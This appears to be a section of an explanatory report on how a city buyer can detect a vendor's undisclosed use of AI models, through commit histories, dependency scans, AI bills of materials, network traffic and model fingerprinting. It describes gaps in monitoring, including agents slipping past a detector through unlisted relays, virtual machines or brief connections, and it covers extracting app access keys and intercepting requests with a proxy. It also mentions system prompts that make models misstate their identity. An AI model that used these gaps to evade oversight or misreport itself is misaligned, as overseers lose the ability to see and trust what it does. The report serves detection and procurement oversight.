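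To test the detectors on unfamiliar agents, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every repository in which it appeared. The 32-measurement detector's AUC was 0.702 when Claude Code was left out and 0.706 when Copilot was. The word-based detector, which had been the best on familiar agents, scored 0.524 and 0.630. At the threshold chosen on the other agents, the 32-measurement detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Its AUC was at least 0.893 for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, but the test data included only 75 commits by Devin and 313 by Jules.

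Performance also changed from month to month. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 and never retrained had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. One likely reason is that a standard line, "Initial plan", appeared in 26% of Copilot's messages in February 2026 but 9% in April, and later became more common again. For Claude Code, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but the detector never caught more than 9.1% of its commits in any later month. Precision for Claude Code still rose from 2.8% to 32%, because its share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Training on another 13 months of commits raised the AUC for Claude Code in August 2026 from 0.705 to 0.752 and made no clear difference for Copilot.

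All these figures are for commits that originally had signatures. Programmers who switch signatures off may use agents differently or edit commit messages more, and Horikawa and colleagues caution that detecting masked commits is not the same as detecting undisclosed use. Some of the commits they counted as human probably had help from an agent, in which case some of the apparent false positives were correct detections.

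### Rules that require a record

Some open-source projects have begun to require contributors to disclose AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 project policies and found that 48.8% require disclosure, 4.6% state that it isn't necessary, and the rest don't address it. Pull request descriptions make up 65% of the places the policies name for disclosure and commit messages only 27%, so a copy of the repository would often lack a disclosure that the contributor had properly made.

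Projects' disclosure rules also conflict. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, requires an "Assisted-by" trailer on every commit with AI-assisted content, as well as a declaration in the pull request. The Python library Requests allows AI tools but tells contributors to remove any trailer that names one as co-author, so a programmer there who leaves no trace of AI use in the commits is following the rules. Some policies ask for disclosure only of "significant" or "meaningful" use (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*), and two honest contributors could easily read those words differently.

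The best evidence on compliance comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers agreed in late 2025 that contributors should disclose their tools. The developer who offered to write the rule down did not commit to enforcing it, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026). From January 2026, contributors were asked in the kernel's guidance to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the tool and model. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names were free advertising for software companies. According to an email sent with the patch, at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting contributions.

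The kernel dropped the requirement in October. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by Claude under the author's direction, quotes the reason recorded with the change: about 10% of commits in the latest development cycle had the trailer, "while actual LLM use is far more widespread". Nobody measured the actual use, so the compliance rate is unknown. If 40% of commits had involved a model, one in four of those would have had the trailer. Beale also found that, between July and September 2026, 30% of fixes to kernel code more than six months old had a declaration of AI help. The share was 34% for first-time contributors and 27% for established ones. The declared help could have been with finding the bug, writing the fix or reviewing it.

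Kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that they would rather have this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, than in the permanent log. Someone who later receives only the code and its history would then have no record of it.

### A full history or a single delivery

With the full history of the matching program, city staff could search every author, message, branch name and file for known traces. Robbes and colleagues maintain a list of nearly 200 patterns for 63 agents. They checked a sample of 399 commits flagged with the help of this list and judged only eight to be clear false positives. The search should include deleted files, because a configuration file that the vendor removed the day before delivery is still in the earlier commits.

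The vendor might instead deliver everything as one commit with the message "Version 1.0". This removes the earlier authors, messages, trailers and deleted files, and leaves little evidence except the style of the code and any remaining configuration files. A commit detector would be useless because it would have only one message and no individual changes to examine. Squashing the history this way isn't suspicious in itself, since a firm may have good reasons to keep its internal notes private, so it should barely change the city's estimate of the probability that the vendor used a model.

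The city therefore needs to settle what it will receive before work starts, and its contract has to give it the right to these records. It should ask for:

- The complete Git repository, with all branches and the original commits, not squashed.
- An export of the pull requests, including descriptions, comments and labels.
- A trailer on every commit that either names the AI tool or states that the programmer used none. The wording should say whether autocompletion counts.
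- The settings of any coding agents, with the dates of changes.
- The identifier of the newest commit, sent to the city every month.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest automatically checking every code submission for a disclosure trailer. The check can't verify that the trailer is true. But if every commit needs one, the vendor can't blame a missing disclosure on a changed default setting, and a false entry of "none" is a misstatement that the city can hold against the vendor.

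The monthly identifier makes later rewriting detectable. Git lets users set any author and date on a commit, rewrite old messages and delete trailers. However, it calculates each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, its message and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old message changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one. If the identifier the vendor sent in March is missing from the history it delivers in December, someone has rewritten or left out part of the record. The reason may be innocent, such as removing a password saved by mistake, and the vendor should be able to produce the original commits for comparison.

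## Finding model dependencies in delivered software

Signatures in a commit history may show that an agent wrote the matching program, but not whether the program needs a model when it runs. To find that out, the city has to examine what the software loads and which addresses it can contact. This is often easier than determining who or what wrote the program, because a program needs explicit instructions to call a model, and a search can find those instructions if they are in the delivered files.

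The city can scan the matching program as delivered. The vendor hosts the invoice reader, but suppose it also offers a version the city can install.

### How a dependency scan works

A scan starts with the package manifest, where programmers list the libraries their program needs, such as `requirements.txt` in Python. An entry for `openai` or `anthropic` names a software development kit (SDK), a library that a model company supplies for calling its models. The lock file is more thorough because, as *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) explains, it records every installed library, including those that other libraries require.

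Tools such as Syft and Trivy read these files and produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Syft covered 44% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects and 100% in Rust projects, while Trivy covered 33% and 84%. Without a lock file, both tools produced an empty SBOM, which a reader could mistake for proof that the program has no dependencies.

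The next step is to search the source code for import statements, such as `from openai import OpenAI`. These reveal libraries that the manifest omits and show which part of the program uses them.

Many programs call a model without any special library. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025) examined 149 open-source Android apps that use language models. Of these, 132 called a model company's API, and 87 of those used plain HTTP requests, the ordinary way for programs to exchange data over the web. A scan that looked only for libraries would have missed more than half of the apps.

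For this reason, the scan should also look for API endpoints (the network addresses of model services), such as `api.openai.com/v1`, and for text in the format of a model company's access keys. If the vendor delivers only compiled software, staff can decompile it or extract its readable text. They need to search every part. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in Android apps, found that some developers call OpenAI from native libraries, which are separate compiled files that a search of the app's Java code doesn't cover.

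Prompts are another useful trace. A sentence such as "Return the supplier, date and total as JSON" has little purpose in a program that doesn't use a model. But the prompt may be on a server instead of in the delivered software. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) analysed 181 Android apps by hand and found standing instructions to the model inside the app in 24 cases and on a server in 58. One app's prompt included an instruction to identify the model as GPT-4, although the app's requests named the cheaper GPT-3.5. A prompt is good evidence that software uses a model, but weaker evidence of which one.

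Finally, the scan checks the package itself for a model. Weight files often have extensions such as `.gguf`, `.safetensors` or `.onnx`, and an inference library such as llama.cpp runs the model. Sorting the files by size is a sensible start because language models are large. An app can also download its model later. Hau and colleagues show code that fetches one from the GPT4All website if it isn't already on the phone. Searching for download addresses could catch this.

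### What scans of Android apps have found

Ibrahim and colleagues built LM-Scout, an automated tool for finding apps whose language models outsiders can use without restriction. They ran it on 2,950 apps whose descriptions suggested they used a language model. The tool decompiled each app, searched for the addresses of ten model services, and extracted any access keys stored in the code. It then wrote a script that used any key it found to request the capitals of three countries. A finding counted only if the model returned the right answer.

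This search produced 65 working scripts. When it failed, LM-Scout installed the app on a phone, tried to ask the same question through the app's own screens, and examined the resulting traffic. That produced another 61 scripts, 13 of which used keys that appeared only while the app was running. Altogether, the scripts worked for 120 apps.

The test with the three capitals is very unlikely to give false positives, since a program without access to a model could hardly answer. But it shows only that a key gives access to a model, which the app may not use. Of the 65 scripts from the code search, 22 exploited a keyboard SDK called Tappa, whose sample code contains an access key. Ibrahim and colleagues found that developers copied the key without realizing that it gave access to a language model. A similar key in the city's software might come from a feature that nobody uses.

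LM-Scout's results don't show how many of the 2,950 apps used a model, because the tool looks only for insecure access. It also missed some apps it could have exploited. When the researchers operated 40 apps by hand and left the remaining steps to the tool, it produced working scripts for 18 more.

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their tool, LLMAID, which extracts library names, function calls, web addresses and model files from an app, then uses a language model to determine what each one does and whether it relates to AI. Two researchers labelled 49,371 of these components from 382 apps, and a third helped to settle disagreements. LLMAID's precision was 98.05% and its recall, the share of AI components it found, was 93.31%. On newer apps, the figures were 97.32% and 91.01%.

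These figures are less useful to the city than they look. The researchers labelled only components that the tool had already extracted, so the figures leave out any calls to remote servers that it missed. The tool also looks for every kind of AI, and most of what it finds is image recognition or data analysis. Only 43 of the 1,366 newer apps in which it found AI were mainly about language, so its error rates for generative models alone could be quite different.

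LLMAID found no AI component in the other 2,453 newer apps (64%), even though Liu and colleagues had chosen them because their store descriptions suggested AI. Some descriptions were probably exaggerated. Other apps may have called a model on a server, or used obfuscation, which replaces meaningful names in the code with random ones. The study doesn't show how common each explanation was, so if a product's advertising mentions AI, a clean scan is weak evidence that the product doesn't use it.

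### Four designs for the invoice reader

The vendor could build the invoice reader in at least four ways that depend on a model, and all of them might look the same to the person uploading a scan.

| Design | What the delivered files contain | Would a scan find the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses a model company's SDK | `openai` in the manifest and an import in the code | Yes |
| The program sends a plain HTTP request to a gateway with a neutral name | An ordinary web library, an unfamiliar address and perhaps a prompt | Only if the request reveals it |
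| Only the vendor's server calls the model | Code that uploads a scan and receives three fields | No |
| The package includes a local model | A large weight file and an inference library | Usually |

In the second design, a gateway is a server that passes requests on to a model. The program might contain this line:

`requests.post("https://docs.example.com/v2/extract", json=payload)`

Neither the `requests` library nor the address would be on a scanner's list of model services, but the contents of `payload` may still reveal that the program uses a model. If they include a prompt and settings called `temperature` and `max_tokens`, the program is almost certainly preparing a request for a language model. A scanner that looks only for known names would miss this, though a programmer reading the code would probably notice it.

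In the third design, `payload` contains only the scanned invoice, and the vendor's server adds the prompt. The city can see that its invoices go to the vendor, but the delivered code would look the same if the server read them with hand-written rules. The city would have to test the service's answers or see the vendor's records to tell whether the server uses a model.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers keep access keys and prompts on their own servers so that attackers can't extract them from the app. A vendor may therefore choose this design for security rather than to hide its use of a model, although it does make that use harder to find.

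The fourth design depends on a model, but invoices don't have to leave the city's machines, and the reader keeps working if a model company closes the vendor's account. Staff still need to identify the model, because a weight file could belong to a text-recognition network that isn't generative. The contract requires disclosure of generative AI, so the type of model could determine whether the vendor has breached it.

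Suppose the four designs are equally common among model-dependent invoice readers, and a scan always detects the first and fourth, detects the second half the time and never detects the third. If the city initially put the probability of dependence at 50%, a clean scan would lower it only to about 27%. A vendor that wanted to hide the model would choose the third design, and the city would then learn almost nothing from a clean scan.

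### False alarms

A scan can also find traces of a model that the program never uses. A programmer might have tried using a hosted model to read invoices, then abandoned the idea but left `openai` in the manifest, so the library is still in the package although nothing calls it. Or a test file might contain `api.openai.com` because it checks that the program refuses to send data there. Both matches are real, but a hasty reader would wrongly conclude that the program uses the model.

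Simple keyword searches produce many false alarms. Hau and colleagues searched GitHub for 33 terms related to language models, filtered the results automatically and checked the remaining 518 English-language repositories by hand. Only 132 definitely used a language model, 340 did not, and the rest were unclear or fell into another category. Words such as "falcon", "palm" and "orca" are both model names and ordinary words, and some discussions mentioned GPT or Claude only because a programmer had asked one for help. In a second search, of code in Android projects, only 46 of 1,151 matches were real.

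More specialised rules also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked at nine apps that only an older rule-based scanner had classified as AI apps. The scanner flagged seven of them because words such as "DecisionTreeClassifier" appeared in descriptions stored in data files, which doesn't show that the apps contained any AI.

To check a finding, city staff should trace the code from the screen or command that starts invoice reading to the line that calls the model. If they find no such path, they can remove the library from a test copy and process a varied set of invoices. The set should include faint, handwritten and badly folded ones, because the program might use a model only when its ordinary rules fail, in which case a dozen clean invoices could pass without the library.

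### Bills of materials for AI

The city could also ask the vendor for a list of the models in its software. An AI SBOM adds models, datasets and related services to the ordinary list of components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which includes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published minimum elements for such a list in seven groups, or clusters. For the invoice reader, they might cover the following:

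| Cluster | Example for the invoice reader |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool, plus a digital signature |
| System-level properties | The system's components, and the outside services that receive invoice data |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer and licence, and a hash of its weights |
| Datasets | The data used to train or test the model, and where it came from |
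| Infrastructure | The libraries and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | Protection against prompt injection |
| Key performance indicators | Uptime, response time and the results of security tests |

The most useful entry for the city is the system-level property "System data flow", because its examples include the APIs of external services. An honest vendor could use it to disclose the gateway in the second design or the server's call to a model in the third. A scan of the delivered files would only sometimes find the gateway and would never find the server's call.

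Neither the G7 elements nor the elements for ordinary SBOMs in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with partners in other countries, are mandatory. The CISA document covers basic facts such as component names, versions and producers. It applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI, and it does not specify what extra information an SBOM for a hosted service should contain. Some laws require SBOMs. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in the technical documentation of products with digital elements. Buyers elsewhere may have to ask for one.

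### How complete and accurate the lists are

An AI SBOM can be correctly formatted and still contain little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. They used an open-source tool that scores each record out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

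Every record had all the required fields, such as a format version and serial number, which accounted for 20 of the 100 points. Fields about topics such as training data and limitations were 19.5% complete on average. Nearly all the records had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. The field for intended use was empty in every record, which was probably due more to the tool than to the thousands of people who published the models.

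These are automatically generated records of public models, so they don't show how well a vendor would document its own product. The tool also starts from a model's name, so it can describe a model the city already knows about but can't search the invoice reader for one the vendor didn't disclose.

There seem to be no published figures for how accurately AI SBOM generators find the models in a product. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) does this kind of test for four ordinary SBOM tools, comparing their output with hand-made lists of components. *AIGen* (2026) presents an AI SBOM generator and rates the quality of the fields the generator filled in for eight machine-learning projects. The researchers had added tracking software to those projects themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the generator would find an undisclosed model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials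 (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 96.2%, but for matching components to known security flaws. LLMAID's figures are the nearest substitute, with the limits described above.

### Declared and verified components

An SBOM is the vendor's own declaration, and a vendor can sign one that omits the model. CISA treats completeness separately from the signature and suggests that recipients look for unlisted components with tools such as binary analysis, which examines compiled software.

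The city should therefore run its own scan and compare the results with the vendor's list. If the scan finds a weight file that isn't on the list, the vendor should explain it, although the file may be left over from an abandoned experiment. If the list includes a local model, staff can compute the hash of the delivered weight file and compare it with the hash on the list. A match confirms that the city received the listed model, but doesn't rule out other models in the software.

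A vendor that rents a model has no weights to hash. Under the G7 guidance, the list's author marks the hash value as unknown in that case. When information is missing, CISA asks authors to state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A vendor that lists no outside services may have left the field blank, so the city should ask for an explicit "none". For the third design, the city has only the vendor's word for that answer until it can check the server's records.

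## What network traffic reveals about model use

Once a dependency scan has identified the services a program could contact, a record of its network traffic shows which ones it does contact. What the city can see depends on where it monitors the traffic.

| Where the city watches | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Inside the client program (the part that runs on the user's machine) | The whole request and answer, including any prompt and model name |
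| On the machine that runs the program | Which program opened each connection, the address it reached and often the name it looked up |
| On the city's network | Names, addresses, and the size and timing of packets, but not which program sent them |
| Outside the vendor's hosted service | Only the traffic between the city and the vendor |

### What encryption hides

Nearly all model services use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind "https" web addresses. Suppose the installed version of the invoice reader calls `api.openai.com`. The machine first looks up the numerical address for that name on a DNS server. It then connects to the address and normally sends the server's name in readable form in its opening message. TLS encrypts what follows, including the access key, the prompt, the name of the model and the answer.

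Someone watching the network can often read the server's name in both the DNS lookup and the connection's opening message. If a machine that runs only the invoice reader looks up `api.openai.com` every time a scan arrives, that software almost certainly depends on OpenAI.

Both names can be hidden. Some programs encrypt their DNS lookups, and a recent standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name in the opening message. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the standard's own warning that this is not enough to conceal a server if the lookup or the address remains visible. But an address may reveal little, because many model companies use a content delivery network (CDN), which handles traffic for many unrelated sites from the same addresses. Anthropic is an exception because it publishes address ranges that it uses for its API.

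The size, direction and timing of the packets, the small units in which data travels, stay visible even when both names are hidden.

### Inside the client: the Cursor case

The best view comes from reading a request before encryption or after decryption. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without naming the outside model it had built on. The same day, a user called Fynn posted a model name found in Cursor's traffic:

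`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" looks like Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. On March 20 a Cursor vice-president confirmed that Composer 2 started from an open-source base, which he said accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. A co-founder called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Cursor's Rush later named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

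The name was strong evidence that the model came from Kimi, since Cursor had no other obvious reason to put "kimi" in an internal label. But labels can be out of date, and the company's confirmation settled the matter. Cursor openly sold Composer 2 as an AI model, so the traffic revealed only which model it was built on.

According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, which sits between a program and the server it calls. The user sets the machine to trust the proxy's certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. The program then sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy, so the proxy can decrypt and record each request without breaking the encryption. It sends the request on to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

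Fynn's own post describes something slightly different, "messing with the OpenAI base URL", a setting for the address that receives model requests. Cursor explains on its help pages that even when customers use their own access keys, all requests pass through its servers, which build the final prompt. LiteLLM, which makes software for relaying requests to models, tells Cursor users that their relay must be reachable from the internet because Cursor's servers will call it. If the setting worked this way in March, Fynn probably saw a request that Cursor's server had sent to an address Fynn had chosen. An ordinary invoice service doesn't offer its customers such a setting.

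Under either account, a machine that Fynn controlled received a readable request containing a descriptive model name. Cursor could have prevented the discovery by using a neutral name such as "composer-2" and translating it on a server that users can't reach, or by refusing to send Composer requests to an address chosen by the user. It could also have used certificate pinning, in which a program rejects any certificate except the vendor's own, to stop an ordinary debugging proxy. Fynn said that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and VentureBeat reports that Cursor quickly did the same for Composer 2. Since a vendor may block later captures, a buyer should save any such capture with its date.

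A proxy is most useful when the installed invoice reader sends its requests to a gateway with a neutral name, because the decrypted request might contain a prompt.

### On the machine: behavioural twins

The city can also monitor network connections through the operating system, which records the program behind each connection without decrypting anything. Canale and Soulis tested this approach for detecting AI agents that employees run on Windows laptops without permission. Their results also apply to delivered software, because a program's connections look the same whether an employee or a vendor installed it.

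An obvious way to find such agents is by what they do. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector that looks only at this pattern must fail. They divide what an observer can see of a program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

A detector that uses only a program's behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and when it connects to the network, can't distinguish between programs that differ only in their names or the names of the services they contact. Suppose one program is an agent that calls Anthropic's API, and another is the same script pointed at PyPI, a public index of Python packages. The detector will either flag both, giving a false positive for the PyPI script, or pass both and miss the agent.

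The invoice reader would behave the same way on the city's machine if the vendor's server took about as long to answer but applied hand-written rules instead of running a model.

#### The test on 24 programs

Canale and Soulis compared four detectors on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents (such as a script that calls a model but can't take any action) and 9 benign programs. Three of the benign programs were twins of agents in the test, five did ordinary programming tasks, and one had inherited a setting for a model's address but didn't use it. They ran the whole test five times and counted a detector as flagging a program if it did so in most runs.

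| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour: a script with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour: any program that does the same | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, based on identity | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation. Based on these counts, a flag from either rule would less than double the odds that a program is an agent. The rules also missed an agent that made no outside connection because its model ran on the same machine.

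Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector first identifies which service a program connects to. It compares the program's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for model services, using the domain names the machine recently looked up and the address ranges that belong to a single provider. It then combines the result with other evidence, such as whether the program runs commands.

Its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Canale and Soulis changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same programs. One earlier version had flagged the program with the inherited setting, and the next had missed all four agents whose providers use shared addresses. Even without those changes, finding no false positives among nine programs would be consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 28%. The agents were also synthetic and ran on one computer. The failure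 of the behaviour rules is a firmer result because it follows from the argument about twins and doesn't depend on how many twins the test contained.

#### What the detector lost over time

Each scan in the main test took place within seconds of a program's start, while the machine still had the name it had looked up in its cache. Windows caches such names only briefly, and a program that holds one connection open doesn't need to look the name up again. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis ran agents that stayed connected to four providers with shared addresses, and scanned the agents every 15 seconds in three six-minute runs.

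All the agents were still connected at the end, but the detector could not link any of them to a provider after 295 seconds. It stopped identifying OpenAI after 55 seconds in the first trial and 10 seconds in the second, and never identified it in the third. Connections to Anthropic's dedicated addresses do not have this problem.

Another agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals, and the detector reported it in 15 of them, or 38%. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, so it could easily miss a program that calls a model only when an invoice arrives.

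The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, the same arrangement as the neutral gateway, and an agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own connections). It would have particular trouble detecting an invoice reader, which probably doesn't run commands. If the provider used shared addresses, the detector would report the connection with too little confidence to trigger an alert.

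#### A better test for delivered software

City staff have an advantage over someone searching a thousand laptops, because they know which program to watch and can decide when it runs. They can install it on a clean machine, start recording before they open it, and keep recording. Sysmon, a free monitoring tool from Microsoft, can log each DNS lookup together with the program that made it, so the name stays in the log after Windows clears it from its cache. Canale and Soulis recommend continuous logging like this to complement their scans, though they did not test it.

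Staff should then compare traffic from an idle hour with traffic from an hour of invoice processing. They should ask the vendor about any connection that appears only when an invoice arrives and sends about as much data as the scan contains, even if nobody recognises the address.

A trial with too few invoices can also miss occasional model use. If the program calls a model for one invoice in a hundred, a trial with 50 randomly chosen invoices has a 61% chance of triggering no calls. With 300 invoices, the chance falls to about 5%.

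A simpler test is to disconnect the machine from the internet. If the matching program still handles a varied set of invoices correctly, it doesn't need a remote model for them, though it could contain a local one. A failure is harder to interpret, since the program might have failed only because it couldn't check its licence.

### On the city's network

Watching from the network is easier to arrange, because the city's firewall may already log lookups and connections for every machine. But the log doesn't record which program made a connection. If city employees use ChatGPT, the log will contain many connections to OpenAI whether or not the matching program uses a model. Putting the test machine on its own section of the network removes most of this confusion.

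Commercial monitoring products compare such logs with a list of known services. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps lists more than 31,000 applications, including generative AI services, but Canale and Soulis quote its documentation as saying that it can't discover anything outside the list. The list would have no entry for a gateway that one vendor set up for one product, and a local model produces no traffic to log.

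### What packet sizes and timing carry

Packet sizes and timing may help when names are missing from the traffic, because many model services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Longer words then produce larger packets, and the gaps between packets depend partly on the model's speed. An attack called Whisper Leak can infer the topic of a prompt from these patterns alone.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic patterns can identify the model. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions, recording 60,000 interactions. They then trained a classifier to name the model from 168 measurements of each recording's packet sizes, timing and order, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

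The main result was a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the share of each model's recordings that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the models. A more detailed analysis, with one recording for each pair of model and prompt, gave 95.7%. Most of the information was in the bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Measurements of bursts alone gave 94.2%.

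The accuracy was 98.5% with five candidate models and 92.2% with twenty, but it depends on conditions staying close to those in training. In a separate test, it fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when extra instructions surrounded each prompt, and to 75% when the models ran at a lower temperature. The invoice reader's vendor chooses both the prompt and the temperature, and the city doesn't know what they are.

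#### Why this does not show that a model is present

The study has a closed-world design, in which every test recording came from one of the ten models and the classifier only had to identify which one. It included no recordings of ordinary web services. If the city gave the classifier traffic from an invoice service that runs on hand-written rules, the classifier would wrongly attribute it to one of the ten models.

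The 97.7% is therefore not a detection rate for model use, and it has no accompanying false positive rate, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. An open-world test would also need recordings from many services without a model, including text-recognition and rule-based ones, to measure how often the classifier mistakes them for services that use one.

The models also differed from those a vendor would probably rent, as they were small open-weight models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own server. Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system, including the software that packages the answer, so the same model at another company could produce a different pattern.

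This method reveals very little about the invoice service, which returns a supplier, a date and an amount, probably all in one message. If the vendor's server waits for the model to finish before it replies, the city cannot observe the timing of the model's output. It can measure only the total delay, and a slow text-recognition program can cause the same delay.

### Legal and privacy limits

A debugging proxy on an employee's computer can expose passwords, private messages and suppliers' bank details as well as the requests the city wants to see. Even a log of names and times can show which tools a particular person uses and when. Canale and Soulis designed their detector never to read content, and they review the European and French rules on such monitoring.

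Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a private employer would typically rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems as the legal basis for monitoring network traffic. Public authorities can't use that basis when carrying out their official tasks, so a European city would need another one. Employees' consent is unlikely to qualify, since employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. The city would also have to tell staff what it collects, limit the data to what it needs and, if the risk to them is high, carry out a formal impact assessment. French law also requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device beforehand, and organisations with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

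The city can avoid most of these problems by using a separate test machine, invented invoices and an account not tied to a real person. It should start with the domain names and IP addresses the software contacts, and decrypt requests only if those don't answer the question. The city's right to examine its own machine doesn't extend to the vendor's network. Laws on intercepting communications differ between countries, and the vendor's licence may forbid this kind of inspection, so the city should take legal advice or get the vendor's written permission before using a proxy.

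### Calls from the vendor's server

When a vendor's server calls the model, the call never crosses the buyer's network, so the buyer can't detect it by monitoring that network. A thread on Cursor's user forum, *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?*, gives an example. A customer had successfully connected Cursor to a model on their own server, so they knew the model was in use and which address to look for. The network monitor on their computer still showed no requests going to that server. Cursor's staff replied that this was expected, because the requests went to Cursor's servers first, which then forwarded them.

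For the installed version of the invoice reader, traffic still adds something to a scan of the files. Take the four designs from the dependency scan: a direct call to a model company, a neutral gateway, a call from the vendor's server and a local model. Suppose again that they are equally common and that the city starts with a 50% probability that the reader depends on a model. If a check finds nothing, the probability falls as follows:

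| Check that finds nothing | Designs it would have revealed | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses in the traffic | Direct call | 43% |
| Decrypted requests | Direct call, gateway | 33% |
| Scan of the files | Direct call, local model, half of gateways | 27% |
| Scan and decrypted requests together | All except calls from the vendor's server | 20% |

The server-side design accounts for all of the last 20%. These figures assume that each check always detects the designs it can reveal, so if a program rejects the proxy's certificate, the probability would stay higher.

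In the hosted service, any call to a model would start from the vendor's server. If the city recorded its own traffic, it would see only encrypted uploads to the vendor and short replies, however long it recorded. The city can decrypt the replies because they come to its own machine, and they are worth reading once in case the vendor's server has passed on a model name or token count. If they contain only the supplier, date and amount, the city should not change its estimate. Any calls to a model would appear in the vendor's network logs, and without those logs the city has to work from how the service answers.

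## Identifying the model behind a live service

If a model call never crosses the city's network, the city has to rely on the service's answers. It can send queries to test three claims: that a generative model produces the answers, that the model belongs to a certain family (such as Qwen or Llama), and that it is exactly the model the vendor named. Only the first matters for the disclosure clause. The other two matter when a vendor may be running a cheaper model than the one it disclosed, or sells another company's model as its own.

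To show that a model is answering at all, the city needs to see behaviour that hand-written rules, ordinary text recognition or a person would be unlikely to produce, such as a fluent, relevant reply within seconds to a request nobody could have prepared for. Naming the model's family requires answers from many known models for comparison. Confirming the exact model requires answers from a copy the city trusts, such as the model company's own API, and some idea of how much answers vary between genuine copies.

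The tests below are meant to identify the model family or the exact model. Their developers evaluated them on services already known to run a language model, so the error rates don't show how often a rule-based program would be misidentified as one.

### Asking the service what it is

Asking a model to identify itself gives unreliable answers. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this self-identification confusion. According to *STEMMA* (2026), models that name the wrong maker mostly name companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

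A vendor can also use the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to tell the model what to say it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three other companies' models that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the answers to identity questions became much less accurate. Even without such an instruction, models gave only their family and maker. Direct questions about size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time.

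Even a wrong name can be evidence of a language model. If a service that supposedly runs on hand-written rules calls itself ChatGPT, it probably contains a language model, though perhaps not ChatGPT. A service's denial that it uses a language model is almost no evidence, because one line in the system prompt can produce it.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A model fingerprint is measurable behaviour that lets an investigator tell one model from another without access to their weights. LLMmap, an early method, sends a service eight specially written queries and uses a trained model to classify the replies. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) credits it with identifying 42 model versions at over 95% accuracy. But *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) notes that some of its queries look like attacks. A service's safety filter may therefore block them.

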